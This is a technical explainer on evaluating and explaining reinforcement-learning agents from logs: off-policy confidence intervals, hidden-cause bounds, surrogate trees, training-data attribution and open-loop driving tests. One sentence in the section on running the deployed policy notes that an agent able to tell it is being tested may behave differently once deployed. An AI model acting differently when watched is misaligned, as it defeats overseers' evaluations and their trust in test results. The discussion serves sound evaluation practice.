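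The theory behind CoinDICE treats logged steps as independent, though it can be extended to environments where the influence of past steps fades quickly. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, object that real logs generally don't satisfy either condition, because each step depends on the one before. Suppose a log holds 1,000 steps from 100 runs, and all ten steps in a run are nearly identical. The log then contains about as much information as 100 independent steps, so an interval calculated as if there were 1,000 is about a third as wide as it should be.

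### Adding generated runs

Some researchers supplement a small log with runs from a generative model, but this can produce a confidence interval that is narrow and wrong. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in an inventory simulation with a true average return of −428.51. An ordinary weighted estimate from a mix of real and generated runs had a 95% interval of −808 to −754. That interval was about 35 times narrower than the one from the real runs alone, and all of it was more than 300 below the true value.

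For averages, *DR-PPI* follows the same pattern as the formula with $c$. It averages the returns of the generated runs, then adds the average difference between the weighted real returns and the generated returns from the same starting states. The added term corrects for errors in the generator. Another method, *CP-Gen*, gives an interval for the return from a single starting state. It measures the gaps between real and generated returns and uses the weighted middle 95% of them as its margin.

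| Method | What it needs | How often 95% intervals or bounds held |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Correct action probabilities, independent runs and a known largest weight | At least 95% by proof |
| Bootstrap with a fitted model | Many runs, and every relevant state and action in the log | Near 95% in large logs, far less in small ones |
| Model-based bootstrap | A model able to represent the environment | About 95% or more on two tasks, lower bounds only |
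| Weighted doubly robust bootstrap | Correct action probabilities and enough runs | About 95% or more on two tasks, lower bounds only |
| CoinDICE | Roughly independent steps and a flexible enough estimate of the ratio | Near 95% on three simple tasks, less on a robot arm |
| DR-PPI | Correct action probabilities and a large sample | 96% to 98% on four tasks |
| CP-Gen | Correct action probabilities, and similar results in similar states | 92% to 98% on four tasks |

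The last two rows come from only 25 to 50 repetitions per task. An interval that contains the true value in 46 of 50 repetitions has a measured rate of 92%, but its real rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 98%. In one of the four tasks, which used hospital records, the "true value" was the average result of a separate group of patients who received higher doses.

The generated runs also made a clear difference in only one of the four tests, a sepsis simulator, where DR-PPI's interval was narrower than the ordinary weighted ones. Its interval was nearly the same width as those in the inventory task, and no narrower than the narrowest ordinary interval in the other two tests. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever valid interval is narrower, but choosing after seeing both can raise the error rate, as it can with the analyst's two estimates.

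### Medians and tails

An average can hide the behaviour that matters most. Suppose the robot takes 30 seconds to clear the left corridor. It usually takes 50 seconds to clear the right one, but 120 seconds in 5 of the 100 logged passages. The median time in the log is 30 seconds. An operator planning deliveries wants to know both the median time in deployment and how often the robot gets stuck.

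Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution instead of its average. For any value $\nu$, they add up the weights of the runs whose result $G_i$ is at most $\nu$:

$$\hat{F}(\nu) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At 30 seconds the sum is 0.2, and at 50 seconds it is 0.96. The estimated median is therefore 50 seconds, and 4% of passages are slow.

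To bound the median, tail or spread, the analyst first computes an interval for $F$ at several chosen points, dividing the permitted error among them. With two points and a total error rate of 5%, each interval is allowed an error rate of 2.5%. Since $F$ never decreases, these intervals also limit it between the points, giving a band that contains the entire distribution with 95% probability. The analyst then searches the band for the highest and lowest possible value of each quantity, and all of these limits hold at once.

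Hoeffding's inequality, applied at the junction, gives an $F$ between 0.19 and 0.21 at 30 seconds and at least 0.59 at 50 seconds, so the median is 50 seconds. The share of slow passages could be anywhere from 0 to 41%, because its estimate rests on five records that each count eight times. The data therefore give good support for the claim that the robot typically clears the corridor in 50 seconds, but not for the claim that it rarely gets stuck.

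Chandak and colleagues also offer a bootstrap version, whose bounds are often much narrower but only approximate. Both versions need the logged action probabilities, and both work poorly for long runs because they use whole-run weights.

### When a ranking is undetermined

A ranking such as "the sensor matters most, then the battery, then the corridor" combines several claims, and it is wrong if any of them is wrong. If ten 95% intervals have independent errors, the chance that at least one misses is about 40%. An analyst who needs $k$ intervals can again divide the error, giving each interval an error rate of $0.05/k$. The chance that any of them misses is then at most 5%, however their errors are related.

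Suppose the average scores of the three inputs are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.02.

| Input | Score | Separate 95% interval | Joint 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Battery | 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| Corridor | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The corridor ranks last. The sensor's and battery's intervals overlap, but it may still be clear which of the two ranks higher. Both scores come from the same runs, so an unusual set of runs may have raised or lowered them together. The analyst should therefore compute the difference between the two scores in each run and find an interval for that difference. Three inputs give three pairwise differences, so each interval has an error rate of $0.05/3$.

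If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the difference is 0.06 plus or minus 0.068. This interval includes zero, so the log is not enough to determine their order. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the margin shrinks to 0.03 and the sensor ranks first. The margin grows when scores tend to move in opposite directions, as shares of a fixed total often do.

In the undetermined case, she could write, "The sensor and the battery both matter more than the corridor. We cannot yet tell which of the two matters more." To say that they matter equally, she would need an interval so close to zero that any remaining difference was too small to care about. She could also tell the engineers that about 30% more runs would be enough to settle the order if the difference stayed at 0.06.

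Comparing more inputs requires wider intervals. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, and each pair's interval has to be about two-thirds wider than an ordinary 95% interval. An analyst who only needs to know whether the battery is among the top three can use somewhat narrower intervals by deciding in advance to test only the comparisons that involve the battery.

### What an interval leaves out

These intervals show how much an estimate would vary between logs collected in the same way. They do not account for errors that all such logs share.

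| What went wrong | The 95% interval | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains no right turns | Sensor's share: 1.0 to 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The log gives the old robot's chance of turning left as 80%, when it was 90% | Sensor's share: 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Doctors judged how ill patients were but did not record it | Deaths if everyone were treated: 29% to 37% | 22.5% |
| The analyst weighted corridor findings by the action taken in the corridor, not by the turn that led there | Sensor's share: 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.2 |

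An analyst can sometimes detect the second error. With the wrong probabilities, a left turn gets a weight of 0.25 and a right turn a weight of 4, so the average weight in the log is 0.625 instead of about 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights would hide this discrepancy and raise the estimate to 0.36.

Mandyam and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in their inventory task, where the logging policy chose evenly among 11 actions, each with probability of about 0.091. They raised five of the recorded probabilities and lowered five others. When the change was 0.01, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value in 90% of repetitions and CP-Gen's in 84%. At 0.03, the rates were 72% for DR-PPI and 80% for CP-Gen. Errors of this size are plausible whenever someone has to estimate the probabilities from people's behaviour.

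The fourth row shows a method that measures the wrong thing, which can also happen with feature scores. If a method tests an input by setting it to zero, and the input is never zero in practice, the interval describes how precisely the analyst has measured the agent's response to a situation that never arises, and resampling will not reveal the problem.

### Showing experts the records that matter most

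Some of these errors are obvious to someone who knows the field, if that person looks at the right record. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find these records by asking how much an estimate would change without each one. The *influence* of a *transition*, one logged step from a state to the next, is

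$$\tilde{I}_j = \frac{|\hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v}|}{|\hat{v}|}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the estimate from the full log and $\hat{v}_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$. They flag any transition with an influence above 5%. For several common estimators, they derived formulas that give the exact influence without repeating the whole calculation for each record.

If an influential transition leads to a state where no similar record shows the deployed policy's next action, the log cannot support the estimate, and expert review is unnecessary. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the transition is typical. When a whole sequence is influential because it leads to one unusual result, the expert needs to see only one step.

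The method was tested on four logs of simulated cancer treatment. In one log, it flagged nothing and its estimate was within 1% of the truth. A smaller log led to a dead end, and the estimate was off by 38%. The other two had influential transitions that an expert would need to check. The error was 8% in the log where the flagged patients had responded typically and 23% in the one where they were extreme outliers.

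The researchers then used real records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy chose the treatment that doctors had most often given in the 50 most similar recorded states. The method flagged six of the 6,863 transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated, although the patient was alert and had normal urine output. An intensive-care specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. In another, a patient deteriorated sharply but received treatment only at the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrongly recorded time. After the researchers corrected these two records, the method no longer flagged them.

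This shows that a few bad records can have a large effect on an estimate and that an expert can find them quickly. It doesn't show that the corrected estimate was closer to the policy's true value, which nobody knew. The method can also miss errors that occur in pairs. If two identical bad records support the same conclusion, removing either one alone may change little.

For an explanation, the analyst can measure each run's influence on her finding instead of on the policy's value. In a log of 999 left turns and one right turn, removing the right turn would reduce the battery's estimated share from 0.8 to 0. She should look at that run before telling anyone what the robot does in the right corridor. Influence depends on the estimator as well as the log, so if she changes her estimator, she has to look for influential runs again.

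### Worst-case bounds for hidden causes

An expert can recognise a strange blood pressure reading but not a cause that nobody recorded. Chandak and colleagues prove that weighting needs no further correction for such hidden causes, even if they affect the results, when software chose the logged actions using only recorded inputs and logged its true probabilities. This is because the hidden causes had no separate influence on the choice, which is rarely guaranteed when people made the decisions.

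In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors treated 500, of whom 165 died, and left 500 untreated, of whom 90 died. Without a record of severity, the analyst can't tell how many of the untreated patients would have died with treatment, or how many of the treated patients would have died without it. If everyone had been treated, between 165 and 665 would have died. If no one had been treated, between 90 and 590 would have died. These are Manski bounds, the same worst-case ranges that apply to missing situations.

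She can narrow them by limiting how strongly the hidden cause could have influenced the doctors. Suppose she assumes that every patient's chance of treatment was between 20% and 80%. The correct weight for a treated patient is 1 divided by that chance, so each weight is between 1.25 and 5. The 500 weights must add up to 1,000. She gets the lowest possible mortality by giving each of the 165 patients who died a weight of 1.25, which makes 206 deaths per 1,000. She gets the highest by giving each of the 335 survivors a weight of 1.25, which leaves 581 deaths per 1,000.

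| Assumed range for each patient's chance of treatment | Mortality if everyone were treated | Mortality if no one were treated |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16.5% to 66.5% | 9.0% to 59.0% |
| 20% to 80% | 20.6% to 58.1% | 11.3% to 45.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 27.5% to 41.3% | 15.0% to 22.5% |
| Exactly 50%, so no hidden cause | 33.0% | 18.0% |
| True value | 22.5% | 30.0% |

The first two ranges contain the truth but can't show whether treatment helps. The third seems to prove that treatment kills, but it is wrong because the doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The analyst cannot tell from the log alone which limit is right. She can ask the doctors how differently they treat patients whose records look alike, and report how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn her conclusion. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

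Hidden causes are a bigger problem when there are many decisions. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside a pool of lava. An expert who can observe the wind moves forward when it is safe and waits when it isn't. In the expert's records, moving forward almost always leads to the goal. An agent that can't observe the wind and copies the forward moves will sometimes end up in the lava.

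Suppose the expert moved forward 60% of the time and was always safe. The records show that moving forward is safe in those 60% of moments and nothing about the rest. An agent that always moves forward therefore has at least a 60% chance of being safe at one step, but this lower limit falls to $0.6^3$, or about 22%, over three steps. Huang and colleagues prove that such a worst-case calculation gives a valid lower limit on the chance of reaching a goal. They assume that the hidden cause is drawn afresh at each step, which may be reasonable for gusts of wind but not for the severity of an illness. For continuous actions, they must also assume that similar actions have similar effects. They aim to train safer policies, and the trained system only approximates the limit.

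The environment may also have changed since the log was recorded. Wang and colleagues, who criticised CoinDICE's assumption of independence, let the environment's behaviour in each state differ from the log up to a set limit. They then compute the best and worst results within that limit. As with the doctors, the answer depends on a limit that someone has to choose and defend.

### Running the deployed policy a few times

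If the operator can run the new robot safely, even a small sample of its runs avoids most of these problems. Because the results come from the policy's own actions, they need no weights, logged probabilities or model of the environment, and hidden causes can't distort them.

Ten independent runs are enough to tell a sensor share of 0.9 from one of 0.2. The analyst can decide beforehand to accept 0.9 if the sensor governs the choice in six or more runs, and 0.2 otherwise. She will be wrong 0.6% of the time if the true share is 0.2 and 0.2% of the time if it is 0.9. An operator about to spend the maintenance budget on obstacle sensors could have done these runs in an afternoon and avoided the mistake.

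More precise claims need more runs, and claims that something almost never happens need far more. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After $n$ runs without an occurrence, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$.

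| What the analyst wants to establish | Runs of the deployed policy |
|---|---|
| Whether a share is 0.9 or 0.2 | 10 |
| A share of about 0.2, to within 5 percentage points | About 250 |
| That a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 runs | About 300 without an occurrence |
| That a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 without an occurrence |

A single occurrence would raise the last figure to about 47,000. The runs must also resemble deployment. Thirty thousand runs in an empty warehouse would provide little evidence of how the robot behaves around people, and an agent that can tell it is being tested may behave differently once deployed.

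For rare behaviours, the old log can be more useful than new runs if the old robot was in the relevant situations more often than the new one is. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often the new robot ignores an obstacle in the left corridor. She queries it in all 900 logged left-corridor states, and it never does. By the rule of three, she can say with 95% confidence that it ignores obstacles in fewer than 1 in 300 such states. The new robot turns left in only 20% of its runs, so the behaviour should occur in fewer than 1 run in 1,500. She would need about 4,500 new runs to establish the same limit without the log. For the right corridor, new runs are the better source, because the log has only 100 right-corridor states and the new robot turns right in 80% of its runs.

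## Fitting readable models and tracing decisions to training data

Engineers often want an explanation they can read instead of rates and feature scores, such as a set of rules for what the agent will do, or the past experience it learned that behaviour from. Analysts can get both from logs, but each requires different data. They should fit the rules to states like those the deployed policy visits. To explain what a policy learned from, they need its training data, even if other agents produced it.

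### Fitting a tree to logged states

To fit a surrogate, the analyst runs the deployed policy on each logged state and records its action. She then trains a decision tree to predict these actions from the states. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action.

The robot from the earlier example slows down for obstacles in the left corridor and for a low battery in the right one. Obstacles and a low battery each occur half the time, independently of each other. The left corridor makes up 90% of the log and 20% of deployment.

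| Tree | Agreement on the log | Agreement in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down if the sensor detects an obstacle | 95% | 60% |
| Slow down if the battery is low | 55% | 90% |
| Check the corridor, then the sensor or the battery | 100% | 100% |

If the analyst limits the tree to one question, training on the log will produce the sensor tree. This tree always agrees with the policy in the left corridor and agrees by chance half the time in the right one. It agrees with the policy 95% of the time on the log, and would score the same on held-out logged states. In deployment it agrees only 60% of the time, while a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Weighting the log to match deployment would have produced the battery tree instead.

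The three-question tree is right everywhere, so the proportions don't matter as long as the log contains both corridors. But people use surrogates because they are simpler than the policy, so most surrogates have to be wrong somewhere, and the mix of states in the training data determines where.

An auditor who can't run the deployed policy can fit a model only to the logger's actions. Suppose the old robot slowed down for obstacles in both corridors. A tree fitted to its actions would split on the sensor reading and match the log perfectly, but it would describe the old robot and agree with the new one only 60% of the time. Likewise, a tree fitted to doctors' prescriptions describes the doctors rather than the deployed policy, even if that policy learned from the same records.

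### Errors that build up over a run

Besides looking up single decisions, engineers may follow a tree step by step to predict how a run will end, or search it for faults because the original network is too complicated to check. The tree's decisions then determine which states come next, so even a log of the deployed policy's runs is off-policy for the tree.

Researchers have studied this problem in *imitation learning*, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Here the deployed policy $\pi$ is the expert and the tree $\hat\pi$ is the learner. Suppose the tree disagrees with the policy with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the policy visits. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical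 bound:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because the tree can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can affect up to $T$ steps by taking the tree to states unlike any in its training data.

Some problems really do show this growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. If its error rate is $\epsilon$ when it receives the correct previous item, the expected number of mistakes when it receives its own predictions is

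$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

Each term is the chance of a mistake at step $t$, which starts at $\epsilon$ and rises towards one half. With an error rate of 5% and 100 steps, the model makes 5 mistakes on average when it is given the correct items and about 45 when it is given its own, so its agreement falls from 95% to about 55%.

Errors do not always build up this fast. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the extra factor of $T$ can disappear if the learner trains with *log loss*, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the expert's action. This requires a deterministic expert that uses the same rule at every step, and a learner that can represent that rule exactly. Under those conditions, asking the expert about new states brings no general advantage. A three-question tree for the robot would meet these conditions,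 but a readable tree usually can't reproduce a large network exactly.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make the problem much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. The result applies when both the expert and the learner are deterministic and respond smoothly to changes in the state, as a linear steering rule does, so it doesn't cover a tree that jumps between fixed actions. If the expert's data are spread widely enough, simple copying works well.

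### Asking the policy about the tree's own states

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce these errors. The analyst trains a tree on the deployed policy's runs, then lets the tree act. For each state the tree reaches, she records the action the deployed policy would have taken. She adds these states and actions to the data, trains a new tree on everything collected so far, and repeats. Finally, she keeps the tree that does best in validation.

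If a tree disagrees with the policy with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the tree itself visits, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the deployed policy takes over afterwards. When the policy can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the square. The error $\epsilon$ can also stay high if no tree of the permitted size fits the collected states.

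VIPER, the method of Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adds information about which mistakes matter. It samples each collected state in proportion to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$ under the original policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the policy takes action $a$ first. The difference between $V(s)$ and the lowest $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action. States where a wrong move loses the game therefore appear often in the training data, while states where the choice of move matters little rarely appear.

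VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger. On the video game Pong, it needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967. Both methods require an environment or simulator in which the tree can act and a policy that the analyst can query, and a hospital log provides neither.

A tree can earn a high reward without describing the policy accurately. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which one surrogate differs from the policy only once in a run, at the turning that leads to the reward, and earns nothing. Another differs at almost every step but reaches a different reward that is nearly as large. The second surrogate would be the better replacement for the policy, but a terrible explanation of what the policy does.

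A tree fitted to a network may also have faults that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues used a program to check a 31-node tree that had played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in trials. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss. The original network did not fail in that case. After repairing the tree, they used the program to prove that it never loses, but the proof does not apply to the network.

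### Agreement and performance in a recent study

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured both agreement and performance. Their system sorts each input into categories such as "low" and "high", finds the combinations that often accompany each action, and writes them as text. It then turns the text back into rules that can choose actions.

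They measured agreement on states from the trained agent's own runs, about 10,000 steps per task. That is the right source for explaining the agent if the agent will work under the same conditions. But they also used these records to build the rules, so the agreement scores are probably somewhat too high. They measured performance separately, by running the rules in the environment.

In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole, the rules matched the agent's action in about 74% of states, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their total reward was only 15% of the highest recorded for that task. Setting the categories differently lowered the match slightly, to 72%, but raised the reward to 20% of that maximum. Terra and colleagues attribute the poor performance to wrong actions in a few critical states.

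The same thing happened in a simulation of mobile-phone antennas. Rules that agreed with the agent 80% of the time scored 10.10, while rules that agreed 70% of the time scored 10.88, close to the agent's own 11.08. An operator looking for a transparent replacement would prefer the higher-scoring rules, but an auditor who wants to know what the agent does would prefer the rules that agree with it more often.

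### Tracing a decision to training trajectories

Rules describe what an agent does but not why training produced that behaviour. To find out why, researchers can remove part of the training data and retrain the agent. Data from other policies are the right data to examine for this purpose, because the agent learned from them.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, did this for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their method has five steps:

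1. A neural network that processes sequences turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar trajectories get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups the trajectories by their embeddings.
3. The researchers combine the embeddings into one summary of the whole dataset, and make another summary for the dataset without each cluster.
4. They train a new agent on each reduced dataset, keeping the algorithm, settings and starting weights the same.
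5. For the decision they want to explain, they find the new agents whose actions differ most from the original's. If several tie, they choose the one whose dataset summary changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster missing from its data.

In a small grid world with 60 training trajectories, the original agent moved right from one cell. The method attributed this partly to trajectories that never passed through that cell. This is plausible, because an agent can learn the value of a route from experience further along it. Removing a cluster of trajectories changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states.

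The results for Seaquest, a submarine video game, are much harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight clusters changed about 90% or more of the agent's actions. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so two players choosing at random would disagree about 94% of the time. If removing any cluster changes almost every action, a changed action is poor evidence that a particular cluster was responsible. Deshmukh and colleagues did not report retraining on the full dataset with a different random seed, which would have shown how many actions change even when no data is removed.

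They repeated the analysis with a second learning algorithm and took the similar results as evidence that the method is reliable. However, the share of changed actions is the same to four decimal places in both sets of results, for all eight clusters. Separately trained agents would almost never produce this, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

The procedure also cannot report that no cluster was responsible. If every new agent takes the same action as the original, all the clusters tie with a difference of zero, and the last step still picks one. An analyst can fix this by setting a minimum difference below which the method gives no answer.

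### The attempt to reproduce it

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tested four claims from *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*. They had part of the original code for the grid world but had to write the rest, and they added the games Breakout and Q*Bert.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the agent's estimated future reward | Held in the grid world, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) or Q*Bert |
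| Each cluster represents a recognisable behaviour | Held in the grid world; in Seaquest they found only one of three behaviours |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Held in the grid world; not established elsewhere |
| People can identify the responsible trajectories | Similar scores to the original, but too few participants to confirm |

In the last test, 20 people picked one of the attributed trajectories in about 72.5% of their answers, compared with 70% for the 10 people in the original study. Even a large study would show only that the attributions match people's expectations, not that those trajectories caused the decision.

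The variation between random seeds is more worrying. In the grid world, the cluster with the most attributions received 50% of them on average over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The next cluster received 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. An analyst who used only one seed could easily have named a different cluster as the top one. Software changes and shorter training may explain some differences from the original results, but they can't explain the variation within the new study. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet generalise to many environments.

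### Would retraining alone change the decision?

Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so the same dataset can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as determining a distribution over trained models. On this view, the analyst should ask how much removing a cluster changes the probability that the trained model makes the decision.

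Suppose that retraining on the full dataset with a new seed changes a particular decision 30% of the time. An analyst retrains eight times, each time leaving out a different cluster of data and using a new seed. Even if none of the clusters matters, there is a 94% chance that at least one new agent will act differently, and she will blame the cluster left out of that agent's training data. Using the same starting weights makes the comparison fairer but does not solve the problem, because removing data also changes the later training batches.

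She should instead train perhaps 20 agents on the full dataset and 20 without the cluster. If 6 of the first group and 18 of the second depart from the original decision, the cluster clearly matters. If the numbers are 6 and 8, she has found no clear effect. She also needs a third group, trained after removing as many randomly chosen trajectories as the cluster contains, because having less data might itself change the decision.

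Testing 100 decisions on one retrained agent does not replace training more agents, because an unlucky random seed could change dozens of those decisions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that results from the same training run share its random variation, so their errors are correlated.

Proper tests take a lot of computation. To measure the effects of removing 50 training examples from a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs. Many researchers therefore avoid retraining and estimate the effect of removal from the model's gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. These estimates can be unstable. *f-INE* (2025) found that three widely used methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

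### Agents that collect their own training data

Many agents collect data as they learn, so removing an early experience also changes what they experience later. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two ways to ask how an agent would have turned out without an experience. The first assumes that the agent still learns from the same later data, and the second assumes that it collects its own new data. Rege proves that replaying the log cannot, in general, answer the second question, and gives an example in which removing the experience has effects of opposite sign in the two cases. The log can be enough if the agent influences later data only through known action probabilities and the log covers the actions that the altered agent would take.

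*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids the problem by considering only how the latest batch of experience affects the next version of the agent. But Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found experiences in a simulated Moon landing that appeared harmful in the short term and were beneficial over more rounds of training. Their method follows effects across rounds. On two simulated robots, its scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with the measured effects of removing data and retraining over two rounds, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method. Filtering data with a method based on these scores made training more efficient, but a correlation of 0.2 is too weak to explain an individual decision.

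*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained a small language model to answer one invented word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning gave extra reward to some responses containing "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without those responses reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect on any seed. The effect sizes are imprecise because there were only 20 test prompts per seed, but the comparison with random removal makes the causal claim convincing.

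The gradient-based methods did much worse. They seemed to find the relevant training steps over four times as often as chance, but so did a control that ranked steps by the size of their gradients and ignored the behaviour. Nautiyal then tried to identify individual responses. One method scored between 0.446 and 0.629 (0.5 is chance) over five sets of generated responses, and two sets from the same trained model led to opposite conclusions.

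### Choosing between them

An analyst should fit a surrogate if she wants to know what the policy does, and trace its decisions to training data if she wants to know why it learned to do that.

The surrogate has to agree with the deployed policy on new states from that policy's own runs. She should report agreement separately for each important kind of situation, because a good average could hide a corridor where the tree is no better than guessing. If engineers will use the tree to predict whole runs, it also has to agree with the policy in the states the tree reaches by itself.

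An attribution holds only if retraining without the named data changes the decision clearly more often than retraining on the full dataset does, and more often than retraining without an equal amount of random data. If the original agent collected its own experience, each retrained agent should also collect its own later data.

Passing this test doesn't show how often the decision arises in deployment. As with any finding about overall use, the analyst would have to weight the attributions by how often the deployed policy visits each state before calling one cluster the main influence on the robot.

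## Replaying recorded situations when actions change what follows

Before releasing a new agent, auditors often put it in situations from an old log and count how often it makes the recorded choice. This is *open-loop* testing, in which the next situation comes from the log whatever the agent chose. In *closed-loop* testing, the agent acts in the real environment or a simulator, and its actions determine what it faces next.

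Open-loop testing is safe and repeatable, uses few resources, and suits claims about single decisions. For example, it can establish that the deployed policy brakes in a recorded situation where the human driver accelerated. A description of whole runs must also cover what happens after such decisions, which an open-loop test cannot show.

### How a small deviation leads out of the log

Suppose a log shows a person driving at 10 metres per second along the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. The deployed car is 1.8 metres wide and always heads half a degree to the left of the human's direction. In an open-loop test, each decision starts from the human's position, so a second later the car would be 9 centimetres from the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the car starts each second from where it ended the last one. If it never corrects its course, after ten seconds it will be 87 centimetres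 from the human's path, with its left side over the lane marking.

Another car might make the same error in the centre of the lane but steer back as it nears the marking. Both cars get the same open-loop score, because the human never drove near the marking and so the recording has no situations that would show whether a car recovers. The score can also be too harsh. A car that gives a parked van more room than the human did may be a metre from the human's path and still be safe.

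*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of distance scores, that they often fail to measure progress, collision avoidance or recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Drift of this kind also makes a copied policy do worse when it acts alone. Reweighting the log doesn't help, because the log lacks situations near the marking.

### What driving studies have measured

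Self-driving offers the best evidence on how much this matters, because developers have scored many of the same systems both with and without letting their actions change what follows. The traditional open-loop score, the average distance between the planned path and the human's, can be surprisingly easy to do well on. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, involve simple straight driving. A small network called AD-MLP does very well on nuScenes without any view of the road or traffic. An analyst who relied on its agreement with human drivers might wrongly conclude that it responds to traffic.

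NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, scores safety and progress instead. As Guo and colleagues describe it, a simulated controller follows the planned path for four seconds while the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. The score is

$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. Failing either can reduce the score to zero. $EP$ measures progress, $TTC$ the time left before a possible collision, and $C$ comfort.

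Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared both kinds of open-loop score with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes where other vehicles react. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the methods in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Smaller distances are better, so a useful distance score would have a strongly negative correlation with the driving score. The distance score's correlation was −0.36 across seven methods (p = 0.43), and the NAVSIM score's was 0.90 across eight methods (p = 0.002).

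Wang and colleagues conclude that distance does not predict closed-loop driving, but a non-significant correlation across seven methods cannot show that. The 95% interval around the published correlation of −0.36 runs from about −0.88 to 0.54 by a standard approximation, so distance could be a strong predictor or a misleading one. The published value also appears to be wrong, since recalculating it from the paper's seven pairs of scores gives −0.14. Leaving out one method, TCP, changes that to +0.37.

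The 0.90 does follow from the published scores, though its interval is also wide, from about 0.55 to 0.98. The pairs come from tables in other papers, so the sample contains only methods whose developers published both results. These methods differ in network size, sensors and how they plan, and a larger network might improve both scores. Several simpler formulas, including the sum of $DAC$ and $EP$, also reach 0.90, so eight methods are too few to tell which parts of the score matter.

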